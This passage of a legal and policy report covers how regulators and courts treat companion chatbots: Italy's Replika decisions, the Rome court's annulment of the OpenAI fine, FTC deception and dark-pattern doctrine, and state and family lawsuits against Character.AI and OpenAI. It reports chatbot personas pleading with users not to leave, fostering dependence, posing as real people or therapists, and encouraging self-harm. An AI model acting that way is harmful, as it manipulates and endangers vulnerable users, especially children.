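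The Garante held that Replika's developer, Luka, had failed to identify its legal bases for processing users' data in time. It expressly put off the question of whether a contract or a legitimate interest could justify the processing. Insurance Journal (2025), carrying a Reuters report, wrote that Replika lacked a legal basis, which is a broader claim than the Garante's finding.

**Transparency.** The privacy policy was available only in English and gave no period for keeping data. It also did not make clear that the service was for adults, since it told only children under 13 not to use the service. One passage asked users to agree to the transfer of their data to the United States, and another implied that automated systems made significant decisions about them. Luka told the Garante that no such transfers or decisions took place in the legal sense, and the Garante used those statements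 as proof that the policy was misleading.

**Age checks and design.** Luka claimed that its mobile app had turned away under-18s even before the emergency order, but the Garante found that on the date of the order there was no age check, either at registration or during use. It treated this as a design failure because Luka had not assessed in advance what might happen if children signed up. It also found a breach of data minimisation, because a service meant for adults does not need any of the data it collects from children. The Garante held that Europe's lack of an agreed standard for verifying age did not excuse Luka.

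This part of the decision also contains the most discussion of emotional content. The Garante said children had faced a particularly high risk because the technology was new and the conversations were highly sensitive. To show how serious the breach was, it cited press reports and cases of self-harm abroad that had reached the courts, but it did not say how the chatbot had contributed to them.

The Garante dropped one charge, that Luka had processed children's data without valid consent. It reasoned that Replika was not offered to minors, so the company did not need a legal basis for processing that was not supposed to take place. This is hard to reconcile with the emergency order, which quoted terms of service that let 13- to 17-year-olds use the app with a parent's permission. In its reasoning on this charge, the Garante mentions the privacy policy but not those terms.

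By 2025 Luka had repaired some of the faults, and its privacy policy now gave a legal basis for each use of data. But the Garante's technicians found that the age gate still worked poorly. A child could register with a false date of birth and then enter the real one in the profile without losing access. Users could get around the 24-hour cooling-off period by switching to a browser's private mode and giving a different email address, even one that did not exist. The language analysis reacted only when users clearly stated that they were under 18, and then it only asked them to confirm that they were adults. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct the age checks and the remaining gaps in the policy.

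Italy did not ban Replika again, although *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the decision that way.

### The fine and Luka's court challenge

The Garante has not made public how it arrived at the €5 million fine. Luka has challenged the decision in court, and the authority has blacked out the passages on the fine while the case is pending. Under the GDPR, regulators must consider, among other things, how serious a breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how far the company cooperated. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, gives only a single total for all the breaches in its summary of the case, so the share for each breach is also unknown.

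2B Advice's *Replika massively violates GDPR* (2025) names aggravating factors, including the large number of users and inadequate safeguards for sending data across borders. The second is doubtful, because the published text accepts Luka's statement that no such transfer took place. There is one better clue in the uncensored passages, where the Garante cited the novelty of generative AI to explain why the failures on legal basis and transparency also breached the general principles of Article 5. This suggests that it regarded poor information about a new technology as more serious than the same fault in a familiar one.

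The fine is at most a quarter of the legal maximum, but it is large by Italian standards. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, ranks it 16th of 543 in Italy.

A note on the Garante's press release about the fine describes Luka's challenge as pending. In the same release, the Garante announced a separate inquiry into how Luka trains the model behind Replika. It has asked what kinds of data the company uses, how the company assessed the risks, how it protects data during development and training, and whether it anonymizes the data.

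### Why a court annulled the fine on OpenAI

Luka's prospects depend partly on another case. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Several charges resembled those against Luka: no identified legal basis for training, a deficient privacy policy and no age checks. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the decision, and the Garante has temporarily removed it from its website.

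The court held that the Garante was the wrong authority to decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, and did not consider that question itself. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles the data of people in several EU countries answers mainly to one lead authority, in the country of its main or only EU establishment. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, and each country's regulator can act on its own territory.

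OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It later set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish authority formally recognised on 15 February 2024. The Garante had already begun proceedings by then, properly in the court's view, but it did not issue the fine until November 2024. The court relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which says that if a company acquires its main or only EU establishment while a case is open, the case passes to the authority there. Which authority is competent can change until there is a final decision.

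The Garante replied that OpenAI's breaches had ended before February 2024 and that the opinion concerned continuing breaches. It had sent Ireland the parts of the case it considered continuing. The judge, Damiana Colla, found no legal basis for the distinction. The opinion's stated subject is "mainly" continuing breaches, which she took to mean only that such cases are more likely to overlap with a company's move. She also objected that a court would have to examine the substance of each breach just to determine who could rule on it, and that one case could be split between several authorities. The court did not rule on OpenAI's nine other objections.

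### Whether the same argument could help Luka

Luka has claimed an EU establishment as well. In its letter of 8 May 2023 it told the Garante that it had one in the Netherlands, which would make the Dutch authority the lead. The two cases compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Luka |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed establishment | A named subsidiary in Ireland | A group of employees in the Netherlands |
| Support for the claim | Formal recognition by the Irish authority, February 2024 | The company's own letter, May 2023 |
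| Formal charges from the Garante | January 2024 | February 2024 |
| Final decision | November 2024 | April 2025 |

Luka's position on timing is better than OpenAI's because Luka claimed a Dutch establishment more than nine months before the charges and almost two years before the fine. If that establishment was real, Italy would lose jurisdiction over the case under the Rome court's reasoning, even though the Garante judged only the situation in February 2023.

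Luka said that its Dutch staff included decision-makers for the product and its language models, but it gave no company name or documents to prove this. The Garante pointed out that it therefore could not even check the claim with the Dutch authority. Replika's privacy policies never mentioned the Netherlands, and its terms of service described Luka as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. By the Garante's account, Luka also argued in its letter that it transferred no data out of the EU because the rule for companies established in the EU did not apply to it, which is hard to reconcile with its claim to be established in the Netherlands.

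None of this necessarily defeats the argument. The GDPR test is whether a company carries on real activity through stable arrangements, so an office with staff can count even without a subsidiary. Employment contracts or a lease might still persuade a judge, but the argument looks weak on the evidence in the decision.

Luka might also use a passage near the end of the Rome judgment, where the Tribunale di Roma cites two rulings of Italy's highest court. In those rulings, the Garante's power to impose penalties depended on there being a company or a stable organisation in Italy, and the Tribunale notes that OpenAI had neither. Taken alone, this would protect any foreign operator without an Italian office. The Tribunale probably did not mean that, because it accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its case against OpenAI when the company had no recognised establishment anywhere in the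 EU. The passage makes more sense as a reason for denying the Garante an exception once a lead authority exists.

Another judge does not have to follow the Rome court. Even if Luka won on this ground, it would not be cleared of the breaches, because under the Rome court's reasoning the Dutch authority would take over the case.

### What the decisions leave untouched

Privacy law gave the Garante enough power over Luka to remove Replika from all of Italy at once, which led the company to add age checks and rewrite its privacy policy. But no decision holds that Replika's affection deceives or manipulates anyone. The first order raised a concern about features that affect users' moods, but this did not become a charge. The later text mentions vulnerable adults only in general phrases attached to findings about children.

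The GDPR might have supported a more direct approach. Article 5 requires processing to be fair as well as lawful and transparent, and under the European guidelines that the Garante quotes on design, companies should not exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities. A regulator could argue that a persona exploits lonely people when it uses their disclosures to keep them subscribed. The Garante mentioned fairness only in criticising the privacy policy, and its formal finding under that part of Article 5 covers lawfulness and transparency. By contrast, three advocacy groups alleged in a January 2025 complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission that Luka designed Replika to foster emotional dependence, IAPP reports.

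Luka could therefore comply fully with the 2025 order by translating its policy, stating how long it keeps data, correcting what it tells users about data transfers and fixing its age gate. The order would not forbid Luka from selling adults in Italy a simulated romantic partner that pleads with them to stay.

The inquiry into training could address the commercial incentive more directly. Operators use people's reactions and conversations to improve their chatbots, and the Garante has not yet decided whether legitimate interest justifies that use. If it concludes that Luka needs consent, users could refuse to let Luka train the model on their conversations. Luka could still tune Replika with data from users who agreed and reward the model for whatever keeps them talking.

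## What has the FTC said about deception, dark patterns and companion chatbots?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces federal consumer law, can examine whether an operator misleads or manipulates people through the persona itself, which Italy's decisions did not address. It does not need a chatbot law to do this, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" across most of the economy. Deception and unfairness are separate tests, and a practice that meets either one is unlawful.

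The Act contains no private right of action, so users cannot sue under Section 5. For a first violation, the FTC usually obtains an order telling the company what to change, and it can seek civil penalties if the company later breaks the order. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

### The test for deception

The FTC (1983) explained how it applies the deception test in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to Congress that summarized decades of decisions. The test has three elements, which the FTC (2016) restated in a policy statement on advertising.

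First, there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers. The FTC does not have to find that the company actually misled anyone. A representation can be express, as when an advertisement promises that an app cures anxiety, or implied by the wording, pictures and setting. For an implied claim, the FTC sometimes needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that people understand it that way. A company has no general duty to tell consumers everything that might help them. An omission is misleading only if the missing information was needed to keep a claim, practice or reasonable expectation from being misleading.

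Second, the FTC considers how a consumer acting reasonably would understand the practice. In a 1963 case, it said that a few misguided people might think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that a baker is not liable for their mistake. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a company targets a particular group, such as children, elderly people or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would react. Terminally ill people, for example, may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure. The FTC could apply the same test to an operator that advertises to lonely people.

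Third, the claim or omission must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and usually presumes the same of claims about health, safety, cost or a product's central characteristics. In other cases it may need evidence, such as a higher price for the product with the advertised feature. The FTC treats materiality and injury as the same thing, because people who would have chosen differently without the deception have already been harmed. It therefore doesn't have to prove separately that a deceived user became lonelier or lost a specific amount of money.

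The FTC generally does not bring cases over obvious exaggeration, known as puffery, or subjective claims about qualities such as taste or feel. But it rejected a puffery defence from a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable. The FTC is also cautious about bringing cases over inexpensive products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, since a seller who misleads customers loses repeat business. That reasoning fits companion apps poorly because it assumes that customers return out of satisfaction, and an attached user may also return out of guilt or worry about the persona.

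### Net impression and failed disclosures

The FTC applies the test to the "net impression", which is what a reasonable person would take from the whole advertisement or dealing, including its images and sounds. The FCC (2000), the federal telecommunications regulator, adopted the same principle in a joint statement with the FTC, noting that literally true wording can still leave a false impression.

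A company can often prevent deception by disclosing the missing facts, but the 1983 statement describes several ways in which a disclosure may fail:

- People read a false headline and miss the accurate text below it.
- The disclosure is in fine print, or the company's other practices draw attention away from it.
- The truth comes too late. If a seller first makes contact through a deceptive practice, it may have broken the law even if the buyer later learns the facts.
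- The disclaimer is a formality that does not change the overall message.

In 2016 the FTC said that qualifying information must be prominent and unambiguous enough to overcome the misleading impression. An operator therefore cannot assume that a small notice saying "this is an AI" is enough, although it is harder to say whether a persona's affection misleads anyone in the first place.

### The test for unfairness

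A company can tell the truth and still act unfairly. The FTC described its approach to unfairness in a 1980 letter to two senators, and in 1994 Congress wrote the test into the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

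Injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. A small loss can be substantial if it affects many people. The FTC wrote in 1980 that emotional impact would not ordinarily make a practice unfair, although it left room for extreme cases with clear tangible harm. This is an obstacle for any case based only on heartbreak or dependence. A case about money users spent under pressure, or about danger to their health, would have a better chance.

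The second condition reflects the FTC's expectation that consumers will normally compare products and leave a bad one. The FTC intervenes when a seller obstructs that choice, and the 1980 letter gives the example of undue influence over highly susceptible buyers. The third condition requires the FTC to consider the benefits to users, so an operator could point to the experiments in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness. The FTC would presumably reply that it was challenging one practice, such as a persona pleading with users not to cancel, and that users would keep most of the benefit without it.

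### The 2022 report on dark patterns

The FTC's staff applied both tests to interface design in *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a report of September 2022 that grew out of a workshop the year before. Retailers had long used tricks such as pre-checked boxes and confusing cancellation policies. Online, as the FTC observed when it announced the report, a company can experiment with many versions and keep the most effective. The report covers e-commerce, cookie banners, children's apps and subscriptions, and groups the problems under four headings, with examples that include earlier FTC cases:

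- **Misleading consumers and disguising advertisements.** Companies make advertisements look like independent articles, or display countdown timers for offers that do not actually expire.
- **Making it difficult to cancel.** The FTC had accused ABCmouse, a children's learning site, of promising easy cancellation and then obstructing it.
- **Burying key terms and fees.** It had accused the lender LendingClub of advertising "no hidden fees" while hiding its fees behind small buttons that many applicants would miss.
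- **Tricking people into sharing data.** It had accused the television maker Vizio of collecting viewing data by default, with a brief notice that only some customers received.

An appendix lists more specific techniques. Rauh and colleagues later found several of them in companion apps, including nagging and virtual currencies. One entry, "parasocial relationship pressure", is especially close to simulated attachment. It means using characters whom children know and trust to push them towards a choice. The staff were thinking of cartoon characters in children's apps, and published the report about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

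The report is guidance from the FTC's staff, not a rule, so it creates no new duties and courts do not have to follow it. Section 5 does not mention dark patterns, so calling a design a dark pattern does not prove a violation. The FTC's lawyers still have to show that the design was deceptive or unfair, or that it violated a more specific statute.

Subscriptions are covered by a specific statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. It requires online sellers that charge customers automatically to disclose the terms clearly, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Unlike Section 5, it allows civil penalties for a first violation. Mufarrige (2026), who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, reported in *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium* that the agency had obtained more than $1.5 billion for consumers and $2.5 billion in total by enforcing the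 Act. Four of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined were unclear about how to unsubscribe. A case about unclear cancellation would probably be much easier to win than one about a persona's affection, and winning it would still remove one way of keeping paying users.

### Staff guidance that the FTC later removed

In 2023, FTC attorney Atleson warned companies against exploiting the "unearned human trust" that chatbots attract, in *The Luring Test*, a post on the agency's business blog. Atleson attributed this trust to people's tendency to regard answers from machines as neutral and to the use of personal pronouns and emojis, which make a chatbot seem human. Users could easily come to think that the chatbot understands them and is on their side.

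Atleson argued that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it causes people to act against their own goals, whether or not the company intends this. Persuading someone to stay when they try to close an app might fit that description. But the post was mainly about harmful decisions in areas such as finance, health and housing, and about advertising inside chatbot answers, and it mentioned companionship only in passing.

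A further staff post in 2024 was more specific, warning companies not to exploit people's relationships with chatbots that offer "companionship, romance, therapy, or portals to dead loved ones", as quoted in Fenwick's *FTC Outlines Five Don'ts for AI Chatbots*. According to JD Supra's *The FTC's five don'ts for companies using AI chatbots*, the examples included a chatbot that gets its user to buy more services, or that pleads not to be turned off when the user tries to cancel. Nomi's personas did almost exactly this when Rauh and colleagues said they were leaving.

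*The Luring Test* is no longer FTC guidance. In March 2025 the agency deleted more than 300 posts from its website, most of them from the term of its previous chair, Lina Khan, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. Wired, which had reported the deletions at the time, named *The Luring Test* among the missing posts. A copy survives on the website of a New York University law programme. The deletion did not change the law, because a staff post could not bind the FTC or anyone else, but operators can no longer read the post as a sign of what the agency is likely to pursue.

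### The complaint against Replika

On 28 January 2025, eight days after the change of administration, the advocacy groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Luka over Replika. Encode said they had filed under a rule that lets members of the public request an investigation. The FTC does not have to open one.

Part of the complaint concerns advertising. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint Over AI Chatbot* (2025), Luka promised therapeutic and emotional benefits without clinical validation, and made unsupported claims about language teaching and financial coaching. The groups also accuse it of misstating research and inventing testimonials, some of which displayed real people's social media handles to appear genuine. These allegations fit the 1983 test well because health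 claims are presumptively material and the FTC could compare each one with the study that Luka cited.

The rest of the complaint concerns the product. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025), a TIME report, describes two of the alleged techniques. A persona sends a blurred "romantic" picture, and tapping on it brings up an invitation to buy the premium version. Personas also bring up the premium version when a conversation is particularly emotional or sexual. The groups argue more broadly that Replika's human-like design deceives people into unhealthy attachments that harm their mental health, finances and social lives.

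The evidence for this broader argument is weaker. Chow cites a 2023 study in which Replika personas gave users presents and started conversations about confessing love, and users became attached in as little as two weeks. Other studies he mentions found that some users felt addicted, but that the apps could also support people. Quick attachment is concerning, but it doesn't show that users believed anything false. The blurred pictures are a more concrete case, since the FTC could examine what users expected to see, what they paid and what they received.

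When the complaint arrived, Andrew Ferguson had just become FTC chairman. In a September 2024 dissent about targeted advertising, he had written that regulators should not sort emotional responses into permitted and prohibited ones. Citing this dissent, Dinçer (2025), in *January 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, questioned how the FTC would treat emotional harm from chatbots. Dinçer is a lawyer at the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the complainants. About 17 months later, when Ferguson set out his plans for chatbots, the FTC had announced no action against Luka. Its investigations are usually confidential, so this does not prove that it rejected the complaint.

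The outgoing leadership had gone further with another chatbot, Snapchat's "My AI". On 16 January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about it to the Justice Department, citing possible risks to young users. EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) reports that the FTC had "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to do so. The referral came out of a review of Snap's compliance with a 2014 settlement. The complaint is confidential, so other companies cannot learn from it which features of the chatbot the FTC considered unlawful.

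Advocates have continued to ask the FTC to act. In March 2026, Truth in Advertising's *Letter to FTC re Shapes* (2026) raised concerns about another companion app's safety claims.

### The study of seven companies

In September 2025 the FTC chose to study companion chatbots before suing anyone over them. It voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (the operator of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which, according to its announcement, allows wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The companies were still required to answer, and had 45 days to submit a sworn report with supporting documents, most of it covering the period since January 2022.

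The FTC presented the study mainly as an inquiry into children and teenagers, but its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) also covers adults and requires many figures to be broken down by age group. The order defines a companion product as any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example to offer emotional support, advice or entertainment. This definition includes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

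Several of the order's questions concern the commercial incentive. Each company must describe every way it earns or plans to earn money from the product, including subscriptions, advertising, in-app purchases and user data, and report monthly revenue and profit. It must disclose any link it has drawn between income and measures of engagement. It must also describe its plans for making chats longer or more frequent, including what it told investors, and list features that have had this effect or are likely to. The order counts messages sent outside the app to bring a user back as chatbot output.

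The companies must explain how they decide which characters to offer or withdraw, and which design choices they made to compete with rivals. They must submit their procedures for reviewing, testing and approving new characters, including user-created ones. They must also rank the 100 most popular characters by number of users, frequency of chats and length of chats, and supply the instructions and other data that shape the 25 most popular in each age group. The FTC could use this information to check whether the characters with the longest chats are also written to be needy or possessive.

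In the order, the FTC also asks detailed questions about "negative impact", which it defines as any actual or potential adverse effect connected with the chatbot's output, its design or excessive use. For tests before and after release, each company must identify the harms it looked for, the measures and thresholds it used, the safeguards it considered and why it rejected any of them. It must also hand over user complaints, concerns raised by its own employees, and research linking the product to harm or to engagement. That research expressly includes A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users, so Meta's tests of its social characters would be covered.

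These answers could fill some of the gaps in the published research. The companies must report daily minutes of use at the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile. The 95th percentile figure would be much more informative about heavy users than a trial with ten-minute sessions. But the FTC can obtain only those wellbeing studies that companies have already carried out. The public may see less than the FTC, because confidential business information will appear only in aggregate or anonymous form.

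The choice of companies limits the study too. Character.AI is the only one of the seven companies built mainly around companion characters. The FTC sent no order to Luka or to the operators of PolyBuzz and Talkie, the two apps that most often responded manipulatively to goodbyes in the audit by De Freitas and his colleagues.

### Ferguson's plans for enforcement

In June 2026, Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that he expected to publish the report "sometime next year", meaning 2027. That would be fast, since by his account such studies usually take about five years. He said the FTC had picked only a few firms so that the report would come out before the industry changed beyond recognition. He added that the companies were cooperating and had begun to send data.

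Ferguson hopes the findings will inform debates in Congress and the states, which he thinks rely too much on anecdotes and prominent incidents. He also wants the findings before the FTC brings enforcement actions. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he said. He nevertheless praised Florida's attorney general for suing OpenAI. At the time of the interview, the FTC had brought no public case against an operator over a companion chatbot.

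Ferguson intends to bring cases under established law on deception, unfairness and false advertising. The AI cases he has supported fit this approach. The FTC acted against Workado over the accuracy of its detector for AI-written text, and against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer". In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the decision as a shift from targeting technology that someone might misuse to targeting the misconduct itself. That distinction offers companion apps limited protection, because Rytr's customers would have had to publish the fake reviews, whereas a companion app delivers its persona's words directly to the user.

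Ferguson expects the companies' answers to show what consumers believe about chatbots, so that the FTC can judge whether the companies' representations are false. This approach suits cases about advertising, such as the first part of the Replika complaint, better than cases about a persona that pleads with a user who knows it is software. The FTC might be able to treat that conduct as unfair, but it would have to prove substantial injury.

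A more recent FTC proposal could widen what counts as deception. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that on 1 July 2026 the agency published a draft policy statement under which deceiving consumers about an AI system's objectives violates Section 5. The FTC was concerned with political bias, such as a developer secretly training a model to distort factual answers. But the same principle might apply to an operator that presents a persona as devoted to the user's wellbeing while training it to prevent cancellations. The draft is not binding, and companies could address the FTC's concern with a clear and conspicuous disclaimer that changes what consumers expect, so an operator that admitted to training its personas for retention could continue to do so.

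## What have states and users alleged in court?

Families and state attorneys general have sued over companion chatbots while the FTC studies them. They make three main arguments. The first is that the operator made false claims about safety, which depends on comparing the company's statements with what it knew. The second is that the product is defective or addictive by design, which requires a link between the design and an injury. The third is that a persona's pretended friendship is itself a deceptive practice. This argument challenges simulated attachment most directly, and courts have tested it least.

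In most of these lawsuits, the defendant files an early motion to dismiss, arguing that the case should end even if every fact alleged is true. A claim that survives this motion is legally viable but still unproven.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the operator of Character.AI, in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later case, retells her allegations. Within about two months of starting to use the app, Sewell became withdrawn and spent more time alone in his room. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. Personas based on *Game of Thrones* characters had sexual conversations with him, and one encouraged him to be involved only with it. He wrote in his journal that when he and the persona were apart, they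 both "get really depressed and go crazy". He was chatting with it moments before he died.

Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher of the same surname). Her main claims were for product liability, which can hold a manufacturer liable for injuries from a defective design, or from a danger it failed to warn about, even if it took reasonable care. She also claimed negligence and violations of Florida's consumer law, alleging among other things that chatbot personas had falsely claimed to be real people and licensed therapists.

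Character Technologies responded that its app was not a product in the legal sense and that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for complaints about ideas expressed in the chats. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let the consumer claim and the claims against Google proceed, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

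The line between design and ideas is hard to apply to simulated attachment. Training a model to sound needy is a design decision, but users experience it as sentences, and a defendant will argue that a declaration of love is expression. Conway did not have to resolve this, and no higher court will do so in Garcia's case, because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and other families in January 2026. The settlement also meant that no jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, confirms that Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits over self-harm and suicide among teenagers.

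Another of the families' suits concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado. Her parents alleged that a persona called Hero told her how much it loved her, and that she withdrew from friends and family after she began using the app. According to a *60 Minutes* broadcast that the Kentucky Attorney General cites, she mentioned her intention to end her life 55 times, and the app neither told her parents nor sought help. This account supports a claim about missing safeguards more directly than a claim about affection, because a persona that expressed no love could also fail to respond to a user in danger.

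### Kentucky's and Pennsylvania's suits

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders in state court on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Coleman sued in the public interest rather than for a particular family, so he can challenge the company's conduct without first proving what caused one child's death.

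He objects to four parts of the design:

- Until late 2025, the app accepted whatever date of birth a user entered.
- Personas imitate people and may contradict the notice on the screen by insisting that they are real.
- Filters failed to keep minors away from sexual content and from encouragement of self-harm, eating disorders and drug use.
- Parents could see how long a child had chatted, and with which characters, but not what they had written to each other.

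Coleman brings five counts. The main one alleges unfair and deceptive practices under Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act. Another alleges unfair collection of children's data, two more rely on the state's privacy laws, and in the last he seeks to recover profits the company should not have made. None is for product liability, although he calls the app "defective and unreasonably dangerous". He wants an injunction, repayment of the profits and $2,000 for each wilful violation of the Consumer Protection Act.

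The company told *60 Minutes* that it had "always prioritized safety for all users". In court it could also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for content supplied by others. Coleman tries to pre-empt this defence by arguing that the replies are the company's own content because it built and trained the system that writes them. His argument is strongest for behaviour that appears across many personas, and weaker when a user wrote the character description that led to the harmful reply, as with the persona that threatened suicide in Chen and Hiniker's interviews.

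Coleman's office blacked out many of the chats quoted in the public complaint because it had agreed to keep the company's documents confidential. More allegations emerged in October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports on a new filing in which the state says chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy four days later.

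Pennsylvania brought a narrower case in May 2026, over a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist. A false medical qualification is much easier to prove than false affection, because a licence either exists or does not. A claim to be qualified also matters to anyone deciding whether to follow the chatbot's advice. Winning would stop personas from claiming to be doctors, but it would not affect personas that only claim to love the user.

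### The suits against OpenAI

State litigation reached general-purpose chatbots in June 2026, when Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer-protection law. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling concerned which court should hear the case and did not decide whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

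Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The states say OpenAI created an appearance of safety partly through age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app and an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent.

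Simulated attachment is a secondary issue in these suits. The states cite some OpenAI models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. But they also complain about dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, bad tax advice and AI agents that break into computers. A court could find OpenAI liable for misleading claims about any of these without ruling on the emotional design. The Arizona Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, also emphasizes deception in its title.

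OpenAI will probably raise a free-speech defence. It has already done so against a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Courts in nine states may now consider much the same allegations at once, and could reach different conclusions because each applies its own state's consumer law.

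Private suits against OpenAI have also multiplied. The company faced five wrongful-death suits in November 2025, according to JCOTS. Bernard and Hendrix report that the Tech Justice Law Project and its partners had filed a dozen cases in California before adding four more on the day the eight states sued. A California court process now coordinates many of the earlier cases. The day before the states sued, a mother filed a proposed class action in federal court over the collection of children's data.

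Google faces a similar claim. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple sued the company for product liability, alleging that Gemini, on school-issued laptops, drew their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession".

In 2025 a large group of attorneys general warned 13 AI companies and brands, including the smaller companion apps Replika, Chai and Nomi. Their letter demanded safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Connecticut Attorney General. Kentucky, Pennsylvania, Florida and the eight other states then sued two much better-known companies. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the most users, but some of the clearest examples of personas pleading with users not to leave come from the smaller apps.

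### How far each theory has got

States rely most on the theory that the company made false safety claims, which is the easiest to fit into existing consumer law. According to Kentucky Attorney General Coleman, Shazeer said in January 2023 that Character.AI would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". By early 2024, the company's website said that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". The company can reply that the first statement was an opinion and the second a goal. Kentucky's case may therefore depend more on Coleman's allegation that the company had data on the risks to children and did not share the data.

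The theory is limited as a way of regulating attachment because an operator that loses such a case can stop promising safety, or add a warning, and keep the same persona. An operator that never promised safety would be harder to hold liable under it.

Defective design claims have made the most progress, because Garcia's survived a motion to dismiss. They also give companies more reason to change the product, since each injury could lead to another claim. But a plaintiff must prove that the defect caused the harm. JCOTS links emotional harm to several features, including flattery, human-like design and techniques that prolong conversations, but finds little evidence of a causal effect across the population. Defendants could also cite the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which warm personas increased attachment but did not measurably change average wellbeing. In a suit over one user, though,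 a complete chat log may be better evidence than any experiment.

Even with good evidence, product liability would not cover many users attached to a chatbot, because it mainly compensates physical injury and property damage. A lonely adult who overspent on a persona, or grieved when the app changed it, would usually need a different legal claim.

Kentucky comes closest to treating simulated friendship as unlawful in its own right. Coleman alleges that the company deliberately designed its chatbots to pass for real people, and he cites app-store reviews as evidence that some users believed they were. He also alleges that the company failed to disclose that its personas would claim to be real. These allegations concern false identity, so they do not help a user who knows the persona is software.

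Coleman's second count might apply even if a child knows a machine is answering. He argues that the company modelled its chatbots "to simulate friendship, empathy, and trust", which led children to reveal private information that the company then used to improve its model and sell subscriptions. On this view, the practice can be unfair because the company uses the friendship to take something valuable. This argument fits the commercial incentive better than any other in these lawsuits, but it is untested, and Kentucky makes it only about children. Garcia's surviving consumer claim lends it only limited support, because that claim dealt largely with chatbots posing as people and therapists.

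### Character.AI's bankruptcy as a test of remedies

An injunction or penalty does little if the company it applies to stops operating. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, people with claims against the old company generally have to seek payment from the proceeds, and the buyer does not take on the old company's debts.

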